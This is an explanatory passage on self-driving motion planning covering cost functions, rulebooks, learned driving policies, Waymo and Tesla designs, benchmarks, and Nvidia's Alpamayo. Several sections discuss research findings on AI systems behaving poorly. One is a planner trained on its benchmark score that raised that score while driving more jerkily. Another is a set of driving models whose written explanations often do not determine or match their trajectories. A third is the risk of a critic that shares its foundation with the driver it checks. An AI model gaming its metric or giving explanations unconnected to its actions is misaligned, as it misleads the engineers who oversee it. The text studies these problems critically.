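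The van also hides part of the pavement. Suppose the prediction software estimates a one in ten chance that someone is about to step out from behind it, and that passing would carry an extra 2.5 per cent risk of hitting them if they did. This adds 0.25 percentage points to the overall risk and 25 points to the cost. Passing after the oncoming car now scores 44 and passing immediately scores even worse, so the car waits.

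### Tree search under uncertainty

Waiting is the best of those three options, but a human driver would probably creep forward and look. A planner that scores fixed trajectories against its current forecast leaves out the value of the information the car would gain by doing this, but tree search can include it.

The inputs are a list of possible actions, probabilities for what the car can't see, and models of how the scene would change and what the sensors would then detect. The planner creates a branch for each action, splits it by what the car might observe next, and adds further actions after each observation. It totals the penalties along each branch, then works backwards, choosing the action with the lowest penalty at each decision and averaging the penalties by probability wherever the outcome is uncertain. The output is an action to take now and a plan for each thing the car may observe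 later.

Suppose that creeping forward costs 3 points and shows whether anyone is behind the van. Nine times out of ten, nobody is there and the car passes at a cost of 19. Otherwise it waits, at a cost of 31. The total is:

$$3+0.9\times19+0.1\times31=23.2$$

That is better than waiting, which scores 31 (lower is better). But the result depends heavily on the one-in-ten probability. At one in a thousand, passing without looking scores about 19.3 and creeping forward about 22, so the planner would pass without looking.

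The tree also grows very fast. With five actions and three possible observations at each of six steps, it has over 11 million branches. Monte Carlo tree search simulates random futures, mostly along the branches that have scored best so far. The planner in *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) instead keeps only a fixed number of partial plans at each step and stops at a fixed depth. Either shortcut may drop a branch that starts badly and ends well, such as creeping forward.

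### Why risk needs a limit

Now suppose the car has no room to creep forward. It waits and sends a remote assistant a question about the van. The assistant sees on the cameras that the driver is unloading furniture and confirms that the van is parked. The expected delay from waiting rises from 30 seconds to 300, so waiting now scores 301. Passing still scores 44, so the car pulls out.

The assistant's answer and the planner's arithmetic are both correct, but the risk to a hidden pedestrian has not changed since the car decided to wait, because nobody has looked behind the van. If the alternative were a 300-second wait, the planner would score passing above waiting at any collision risk up to 2.87 per cent. Even the 0.3 per cent risk in this example would mean a crash in about one of every 330 such manoeuvres.

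A constraint prevents this. If the planner may not choose any trajectory with a collision risk above 0.1 per cent, it rejects this pass no matter how long the wait. The car then has to find another route or wait until it can see behind the van. If it sees that nobody is there, the risk falls back to 0.05 per cent and the car may pass.

The remote assistant's information changed only the estimated delay, so it should have affected only the choices that depend on how long the van will stay. An assistant who could confirm that nobody was behind the van would change the estimated risk, but assistants usually watch through the car's own cameras, which the van also blocks. Remote assistants can therefore be very useful for explaining what the car sees, but they are much less useful for identifying what is hidden from it.

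A solver that treats a limit as absolute would return no answer if every trajectory exceeded it, as may happen when a child runs out five metres ahead. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore make only the physical bounds on speed, steering and acceleration absolute. Their planner can break any other rule, but incurs a penalty for doing so. These rules fall into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The penalty in the top tier is about 100 million times the penalty in the bottom tier.

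A large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a small breach of safety. The planner also squares each breach before calculating its penalty, so small breaches add almost nothing. In the tests, it came closer to other road users than its own safety distance in 2.5 per cent of steps. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their weights favour the ranking but do not guarantee it.

### Ranked rules

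A rulebook guarantees that more important rules take priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome breaks it. This could be the time spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the energy transferred to people's bodies for a collision rule. In the simplest version, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie. If the collision rule ranks above comfort, the planner will never accept a worse collision in exchange for a smoother ride.

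One of Censi and colleagues' examples resembles the van case. An obstacle blocks the lane, and the car can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. It squeezes past if the rulebook ranks keeping to the lane above clearance, and crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. A rulebook can also leave two such rules unranked, so that a regulator can set the rankings that matter and developers can decide the rest. In another example, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault, the car hits the obstacle. Many people would want to know how badly each crash would hurt someone before agreeing with that choice.

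A strict ranking can also leave the car stuck. Waiting behind the van has a collision risk of 0.01 per cent, against 0.05 per cent for passing once the pavement is clear, so a car that always chooses the lower risk will keep waiting. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold and treats every risk below it as equally acceptable, so that lower-ranked rules can determine the choice. The car will still wait if keeping to the lane ranks above avoiding delay, so Censi and colleagues rank a rule against staying blocked above the lane rule.

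The threshold can change which action the car chooses. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is doing 54 kilometres an hour, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, the chance that one of them steps into the road is 0.1 per cent. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 per cent, because some of them take this as an invitation to cross. Braking to a stop or moving a metre sideways would avoid a collision. If the rulebook allows a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the car holds its speed. Under a stricter limit, it stops or moves over, depending on how far it may stray from the middle of its lane.

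Measured by the square of the impact speed, the expected harm of slowing gently is nearly eight times that of holding speed, even though slowing gently seems like the cautious compromise. It ranks best only under some measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes, because a crash would happen at a lower speed. An instruction to "be careful" is therefore not specific enough, and someone has to choose both the measure and the limit.

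Some rankings should also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers usually set the weights by hand. They test the car on the road or in simulation, then adjust the weights if it drives too timidly or too abruptly. They can also automate the search. Look tried random settings for each planner on 120 recorded scenes and kept those that came closest to the human driver's path with the fewest collisions. Weights that suit one set of roads may not suit another. When Look moved the planners to a different simulator without retuning them, the one that searches the time and distance graph barely accelerated from its starting speed.

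How much the weights matter depends on the rest of the planner. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory by multiplying its safety scores by a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). A safety score of zero makes the whole score zero. Halving or doubling the first two weights changed the result by at most 0.33 points out of 100, because the system chooses between proposals from two planners that are already good. Werling's planner had hundreds of candidates, and the ratio between two weights determined whether it followed or overtook recklessly.

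Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate. They would let developers learn less critical numbers from data, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, so that a car can adapt to local habits while the safety rules keep the highest priority.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from human driving. The software generates the candidates a driver could have chosen, finds the one closest to what they did, and looks for weights that make such choices likely. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a common formula for the probability of choosing candidate $i$:

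$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-C_i}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j}}$$

$C_i$ is the candidate's weighted cost, and the sum is over all candidates. Drivers are most likely to choose the candidate with the lowest cost, but they sometimes choose others. That work concerns small personal vehicles. *HAD-Gen* (2025) applies the same approach to road traffic, sampling candidates along the lane much as Werling and colleagues do.

Suppose that drivers behind a parked van can cross the line after 2 seconds or wait 8 seconds for the van to leave, and that 73 per cent cross. The formula fits if the penalty is 0.5 for each second of delay and 2 for crossing the line. It fits equally well if the penalties are 1 and 5. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of the method, since several objectives can produce the same behaviour. More varied data helps to distinguish them. If the wait were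 12 seconds, the first pair of weights would predict that 95 per cent of drivers cross, and the second 99 per cent.

Human driving is a poor source for the most important weight, which sets how a car should trade a one in a million risk of a crash against a minute's delay, because recorded drivers hardly ever crash. They also speed, so a method that fits weights to their behaviour will give breaking the speed limit a low penalty. Similarity to a human driver can also be a misleading test of quality. Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller roughly matched the human drivers on safety and traffic rules, but scored 10 percentage points lower on two rules that measured how closely it followed the path the human had taken.

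Some systems train a network to produce the costs. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that these systems have often driven worse than networks that output a trajectory directly, partly because much of their training covers places the car could never reach. Its method learns costs only for futures the car could reach.

### A simple planner that beat the learned ones

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead outscored the best learned planner in its tests. By then, many researchers expected networks trained on human driving to replace hand-written planners. The tests used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores each scene out of 100 and usually gives zero for a crash that is the car's fault. In closed-loop tests, where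 the planner's own choices determine where the car goes next, the formula scored 77 with traffic that reacts to the car and 76 with traffic that does not, while the best learned planner scored 72 and 73.

Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 and 93. It finds the lane to follow and assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates the resulting 15 trajectories for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If it predicts a crash within two seconds, it brakes hard. The winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition added a learned component to PDM-Closed to predict the human driver's path more accurately. That component changed only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used for steering, so the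 rules still determined how the car drove.

The result showed that the learned planners of the time were weak, but it also made PDM-Closed look better than it was. The simulator supplied perfect perception and a detailed map, and the planner's scoring formula closely resembled the one used to judge it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) shows why this similarity matters, because training another planner directly on the nuPlan score raised its score but also increased its peak jerk.

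A blocked lane is close to a worst case for PDM-Closed, the best-known simple planner, because it cannot change lanes and can move at most a metre to either side of the lane's centre. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on rarer situations, where its score fell to 42. It got past a parked vehicle in only one of ten scenes, the one without oncoming traffic.

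Other planners have since outscored PDM-Closed on its own benchmark. With reacting traffic, Le Large and colleagues list PDM-Closed at 92.1 and GIGAFLOW at 93.8. GIGAFLOW is a network trained entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation. Their own system, Mosaic, scores 94.2 with reacting traffic and 95.6 with traffic that does not react. At each moment, Mosaic chooses between a proposal from PDM-Closed and one from a mostly learned planner. On the rarer situations, it scores 54 overall but only 27 for overtaking parked vehicles. On a different benchmark, NAVSIM, the learned planner in *CLOVER* (2026) scores 94.5, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for human drivers.

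Rule-based planners are still competitive in some settings. The one in *RAD-LAD* (2026) also beats PDM-Closed, by replanning its route as conditions change. In simulated roadworks, *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that PDM-Closed outscored purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points when other traffic did not react, though a hybrid planner scored even higher.

Look's comparison is more demanding because the planners do not get perfect perception. He took UniAD, a network that goes from camera images to a trajectory, and replaced only its final planning step with each of 16 textbook planners. Nine of them drove better than the original. The best, which combines hybrid A\* with the kind of optimization used in model predictive control, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, although a newer learned model reached 44.9 on the same scenes. UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the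 textbook planner finished the route using the same perception. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car steered straight at it, because the forecasts it relied on did not include that possibility.

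## Driving policies learned from data

The planners in the previous section searched for a trajectory and scored it with a cost function that people had designed. A learned policy skips most of that search. A network takes in what the car senses and outputs a trajectory, or the steering and acceleration directly. If developers train the network as a whole, from sensor data to that output, it is an *end-to-end model*. Developers of learned policies still have to define good driving, either by choosing examples for the network to copy, by writing a reward for what happens when it drives, or both.

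### Copying a driver

Imitation learning starts with recordings. Each one pairs what the sensors picked up at one moment with the trajectory the driver then took. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the average gap between its trajectories and the driver's:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i)-\tau_i^{*}\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the sensor data in example $i$, $\tau_i^{*}$ is the trajectory the driver took, and $\pi_\theta$ is the network with adjustable weights $\theta$. The penalty $\ell$ grows with the distance between the driver's trajectory and the network's. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd recordings don't dominate the training.

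The best action now means the one closest to what the recorded driver did. The training loss has no term for collisions, so a trajectory half a metre to the left of the driver's gets the same penalty whether that half metre contains empty road or a cyclist.

Small errors also compound. A competent driver seldom strays far from the middle of the lane, so few recordings show how to get back. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position that its training hardly covered, where the next error is likely to be larger. In a pessimistic case, the policy has a small chance $\epsilon$ of a first mistake at each step and drives badly from then on. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

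$$\frac{\epsilon\,T^2}{2}$$

Suppose a car takes ten steps a second, has a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and doesn't recover after its first mistake. On average, it will take about 5 bad steps in a 10-second drive and nearly 20 in a 20-second drive. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps.

### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning lets the network drive, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it according to the results. Training tries to maximize the expected total reward:

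$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right], \qquad r_t=R_t\prod p_t-P$$

The first formula is standard, and the second is the reward that Shi and colleagues chose. $R_t$ rewards progress along the route. Each $p_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a milder fault. $P$ is a large penalty for a serious fault, such as hitting something or running a red light, that also ends the drive. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash five seconds away would count about 61 per cent as much as a crash now.

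The network learns in a simulator to choose the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the drive. If the car drifts, training includes the drift and whatever follows, so the network also practices recovering.

Shi and colleagues trained a network by imitation on about 3.1 million samples from the CARLA driving simulator. They then kept that network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on, which shifts the planned path sideways at four points and changes the target speed. By running 64 copies of the simulator at once, they collected 100 million samples in about six days.

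The hardest test has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The imitating network succeeded on none of them and had an average driving score of 18.4 out of 100. With the add-on, which corrects only the network's last step, it succeeded on 25 per cent and scored 39.9.

People still define what counts as good driving, but they now write it as a reward. The software needs the reward only during training, so the car's code may contain no explicit penalty for crossing a lane marking. A badly chosen reward causes the same trouble as a badly chosen cost function. For example, the planner from the previous section braked and accelerated more jerkily because it was trained on the same benchmark score used to evaluate it.

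Some policies, such as Apple's GIGAFLOW (2025) from the previous section, learn only from driving among copies of themselves. This self-play produces many near-misses and standoffs that would be rare in recordings. But the other cars in training drive like the policy being trained, and real drivers may follow local habits that never arose in self-play. GIGAFLOW's nuPlan score also comes from a simulator with perfect perception, whereas Shi and colleagues' network had to drive from camera images.

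### Waymo's three-part model

In 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that treated nearly the whole driving task as a language problem. Its inputs were camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion written as text, according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, slides by Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke. Its output was the car's future positions. It could also list nearby objects and describe the road layout.

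EMMA never became the driving system in Waymo's taxis. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's researchers found it weak at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model of this kind is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

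The current design keeps a Gemini-trained model but uses it for less. A *sensor fusion encoder* handles whatever needs a fast response. It combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The embeddings can capture details that no engineer defined, such as a pedestrian's posture. Dolgov says the design includes them because nobody can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver".

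A slower *vision-language model*, a network that processes images and text together, runs alongside the encoder. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lanes beside it may be physically clear, so the encoder's list of objects gives no reason to stop. The vision-language model can supply a signal that leads the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow to control the car in real time and too weak at judging space to work alone.

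A third network, the *world decoder*, receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates trajectories for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists driving actions and predictions for other road users among the decoder's outputs. During training, errors in those outputs are used to correct all three networks, so the encoder gradually changes what it passes on to suit the decoder. In the car, a separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

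The full-sized networks are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses *distillation*, which trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The student learns to choose roughly the trajectory the teacher would have proposed. Distillation can work better than training a small network from scratch, because the teacher can produce outputs for any situation, including many in which no human driver was ever recorded.

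Waymo trains two other models from the same foundation, a simulator and a critic. The simulator generates traffic and artificial sensor data, so engineers can change the weather or make a car pull out. A newer version, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026), can start from a real event and continue it with generated camera and lidar images. The critic can flag poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, both in simulation and in recordings from the fleet.

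These models work together in two loops. In the inner loop, the driver model practises in the simulator and gets rewards or penalties. In the outer loop, the critic flags a poor decision from a real trip, and Waymo generates a better alternative for training. The revised driver then goes through simulation and a safety review before release. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage.

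Waymo's driver, simulator and critic all come from one foundation model, so they may share its weaknesses. This could limit the critic's usefulness as a check on the driver, which Waymo says would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". If the foundation model tends to mistake a certain kind of trailer for open road, the simulator may never generate that trailer properly, and the critic may not flag a near-miss with it. Waymo can find such errors through real trips and human engineers, but probably only after the errors have had a noticeable effect.

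### Tesla's single network

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single large network that takes in raw video and other data and outputs the car's next action. It has no equivalent of Waymo's three named parts. He estimated that 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, plus the route and the car's own motion, come to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that such networks process. The output is about two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration.

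With so much input, the network can easily learn the wrong reason for an action. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla addresses this by collecting data on unusual events from its customers' cars and training on it, since most ordinary driving adds little to the training.

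Elluswamy said that Tesla had used separate perception and planning modules because they were easier to debug. Tesla replaced them with a single network partly because the perception module passed too little information to the planner, especially about how uncertain its estimates were, and partly because a single network takes a predictable amount of time to run. The reason he has stressed most is that engineers find it very hard to write human values as code.

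Elluswamy's main example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane works poorly when the road ahead is clearly empty, and Elluswamy argued that it is hard to quantify how bad it is to drive through a puddle. He has called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and written that by training on human data, robots "learn values that are aligned with what humans value", as Teslarati reports.

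The planner in the van example easily handled a single trade-off of this sort. It applied a 5-point penalty for crossing the centre line, and an engineer could add a 3-point penalty for driving through a puddle. But the right penalty depends on the puddle's depth, the car's speed and whether someone is standing where the water will land, and the next road may present a different hazard, such as a flock of geese. Elluswamy is right that nobody could write all of this down. Learning from examples is a sensible way to cover cases that engineers never list.

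The case for leaving the important values to the data is weaker, because a network that copies drivers will tend to copy their speeding too unless its developers prevent it. Tesla intends to use reinforcement learning in simulation, so someone has to write a reward for at least some of these choices. The values may then be harder to inspect than a written list of weights, because they are spread across the network.

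Engineers can also have the network predict objects, traffic lights, road edges and the space that nearby things occupy, or describe its driving decision in words. Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary because only the control actions matter in the car, but they help engineers debug the system. When a car parks too close to another vehicle, for instance, engineers can check whether the network's three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene was wrong.

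Tesla has also built a simulator from the same recordings. Given what has happened so far and an action, it generates what all eight cameras would record next. The driving network produces actions from sensor data, so connecting the two lets the network drive through generated video for several minutes. Elluswamy showed a scene in which older software had passed too close to a pedestrian. When newer software was run on the same scene, it gave the pedestrian more room.

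### How far apart the two designs are

Understanding AI argues convincingly that the common description of Waymo's software as hand-written rules and Tesla's as modern AI is out of date. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and says that such a system can still have separate parts. By that definition, both companies train end to end. Both also test in a learned simulator, collect data on rare events from their fleets, and use language models or language output for unusual scenes.

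The main difference is that, while the car is driving, Waymo's system always produces explicit objects and road features between the sensor input and the trajectory, whereas Tesla's can produce them but does not have to use them to choose a driving action. The companies also disagree about sensors and maps, as described earlier.

Understanding AI suggests that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would closely resemble those of Tesla and Wayve, a British company that also favours a single network. The diagrams would look similar, but removing the encoder would also remove the lidar, the radar and the explicit objects, which Waymo considers essential to its safety case. The comparison is more persuasive for Wayve, whose own diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system".

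Tesla and Waymo each think the other's approach can improve only so far. Tesla's Elluswamy says this of modular systems, and cites his network's ability to drive in China before Tesla had trained it on any Chinese data. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo says the company tried pure end-to-end systems, but they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt favour a company with a long head start.

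Waymo has the stronger record of driving without anyone at the wheel, so its judgement deserves some weight. But as in the dispute over sensors, the companies differ in too many ways for their results to show how much the architecture contributed. A fair test would mean training both designs on the same data and driving them in the same places.

### Why good scores on recordings mislead

Waymo and Tesla agree that open-loop tests can be misleading. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and outputs a trajectory, but no car follows it. The next scene comes from wherever the human driver went, so an error that would have put the car half a metre off course never compounds. Waymo compares such tests to stepping into a video replay, and Tesla's Elluswamy warned that a network can look "amazing" in them and still drive badly.

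The usual open-loop score, the average distance from the human's trajectory, penalizes good driving that differs from the human's, as discussed in the previous section. It can also reward a network for carrying on as before, since that is what drivers do most of the time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a simple network matched the best systems on one dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

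Wang and colleagues compared seven systems on open-loop and closed-loop tests. UniAD had the smallest average open-loop error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 metres. Across the seven systems, error and driving score were not significantly correlated.

A better open-loop score, such as NAVSIM's, narrows the gap with closed-loop testing. NAVSIM checks each four-second trajectory for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Across eight systems, its ranking agreed well with the closed-loop ranking (a correlation of 0.90). Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, too narrow a range to show that collisions matter less.

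SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight systems and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to its caution, which they say brought penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the closed-loop test they used reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score.

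Open-loop tests are still useful for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research which found that, within a single family of models, those with lower open-loop loss consistently had fewer closed-loop failures. This relationship did not hold between different designs.

The closed-loop test in their comparison was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Other vehicles respond to the car, and each route contains one dangerous situation. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without an offence. These are some of the best results published by mid-2026, with UniAD for comparison:

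| System | Driving score | Routes succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 | 70.0 |
| DiffRefiner | 87.1 | 71.4 |
| TF++ with VLAAD-MIL | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| CLEAR | 86.8 | 69.5 |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4 |

The leading system fails three routes in ten, despite a driving score near 90. That score implies an average of about 64 on the failed routes, roughly what a car would get for completing a route but hitting one vehicle.

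The routes are also only about 150 metres long, which makes them easier to complete. A car with a 70 per cent chance of getting through one dangerous situation would have only a 17 per cent chance of getting through five in a row, if the chances were independent. CLEAR succeeds on 69.5 per cent of these routes but on only 25 per cent of the longer ones mentioned earlier. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), which reports the third result in the table, also warns that the models have already trained in the simulated towns where the test takes place.

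*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort score in the Bench2Drive test mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between the two was 0.97, and it fell to 0.06 with a corrected formula.

Some tests are closed-loop only for the car being tested. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports results from AlpaSim, which redraws a real scene from wherever the model has driven the car. In that test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the model brakes earlier than the human driver did, a recorded car may hit it from behind, because that car's driver had no reason to slow down in the original scene. An engineer would have to examine the crash to know whether the model or the simulator caused it.

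### Models that write a reason first

Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they produce a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system that converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens. A vision-language model uses these tokens to generate the explanation, called a "chain of causation", which links a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A second network, the action expert, then generates 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (how sharply the car turns), spaced a tenth of a second apart.

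The two parts have different losses, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out. The language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the next word of the reference explanation. The action expert uses *flow matching*. Training mixes the recorded driver's actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion set by a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network $v$ predicts the direction from the noise to the actions:

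$$z=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,a, \qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z,t)-(a-\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

In the car, the action expert starts from fresh noise and moves step by step in the predicted direction until it reaches a usable trajectory. This is still imitation, but it avoids a serious weakness of squared-distance losses, which push a network towards the average of the drivers' paths. That average may run into something, as in the earlier junction example. A flow-matching network can instead produce any one of the paths, depending on its starting noise.

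Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a trajectory. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. It takes 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the quality of its explanations by 45 per cent, as graded by another AI model, and their consistency with the car's actions by 37 per cent.

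According to Nvidia, the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion in the reasoning model and 2 billion in the action expert. Nvidia released the model openly in August 2026 and has also released AlpaGym, which trains such models on the results of their own driving in simulation (Nvidia, 2026).

### Whether the reason explains the trajectory

A written reason for a car's action would be very useful to an engineer investigating a crash if it had helped determine that action. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models use the same visual features to produce the text and the trajectory separately. In those models, the text may be a plausible account that played no part in the choice of trajectory.

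The network that produces Alpamayo's trajectory receives the text as an input but could learn to ignore it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether it does. They edited the text while keeping the scene the same, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the trajectory moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

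In two of the four models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory only about 3 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it about 16 per cent as much. Both models seem to depend more on having some text in that position than on what the text means.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to changes in its text. Changing the decision stated there had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and trajectory weak, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. The most effective edit moved the end of the trajectory about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

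The same study also compared the direction stated in each unedited explanation with the side on which the trajectory ended. The two agreed in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, they agreed in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though editing its text had little effect on the trajectory. An explanation can therefore describe an action correctly without having caused it.

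Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to how the test measured direction. A car may finish nudging round a stopped truck before its six-second trajectory ends, and a bend in the road can easily shift the endpoint more than the nudge does. Measuring direction at the endpoint would then count some accurate explanations as wrong. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns, and those are much easier to classify. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested also lacked the reinforcement learning that Nvidia credits with improving consistency, but Alpamayo-1.5 had that training and did no better on direction.

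In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning it, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new trajectory did not always match the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify what was causing the car's behaviour and what would change it. A model's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its trajectories. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, while the general-purpose model from the same family as its language component answered 71 per cent correctly. Some of that gap may come from formatting, since the test counted unreadable answers as wrong. The paper also reports that giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations in one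 scene did not change its trajectory. That scene is probably not typical, because Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect in a test covering 349 driving events.

There is other evidence that driving models can rely on shortcuts. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that its models planned much worse without the prior information they received as text, even when they were trained on reasoning first and planning afterwards. Shi and colleagues also showed that a model can improve its driving without writing out its reasoning. They switched off their model's language output during reinforcement learning, which more than doubled its score on the long routes.

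These tests did not include Tesla's network. Elluswamy has suggested treating the network's extra outputs as "reasoning traces", and says that they allow Tesla to make guarantees about the network's behavior in rare situations. A correct trace would show, for example, that the network had detected a blocked road. But to show that the car stopped for that reason, Tesla would have to change the trace, or the part of the network that produces it, and check that the driving changed too.

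## Checks on a trajectory before it is carried out

Engineers can check whether a trajectory would hit something without knowing why a network chose it. Developers can add separate software after the planner, known as a validation layer, to test each trajectory before the car follows it. This is a much smaller job than planning, because the planner has to find a good trajectory among a huge number of possible ones, while the validation layer only has to check a few things about one, such as whether the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

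Test mileage is a poor substitute for such a check. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driving-technology company Mobileye, put the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers at about one per million hours. They expect the public to want machines that are a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take around 30 billion miles, or a billion hours, and even then a system with twice the acceptable rate of fatal crashes would have a 14 per cent chance of having none. Developers would also have to repeat the test after every change to the planner, whereas they can retrain the planner without changing the validation layer.

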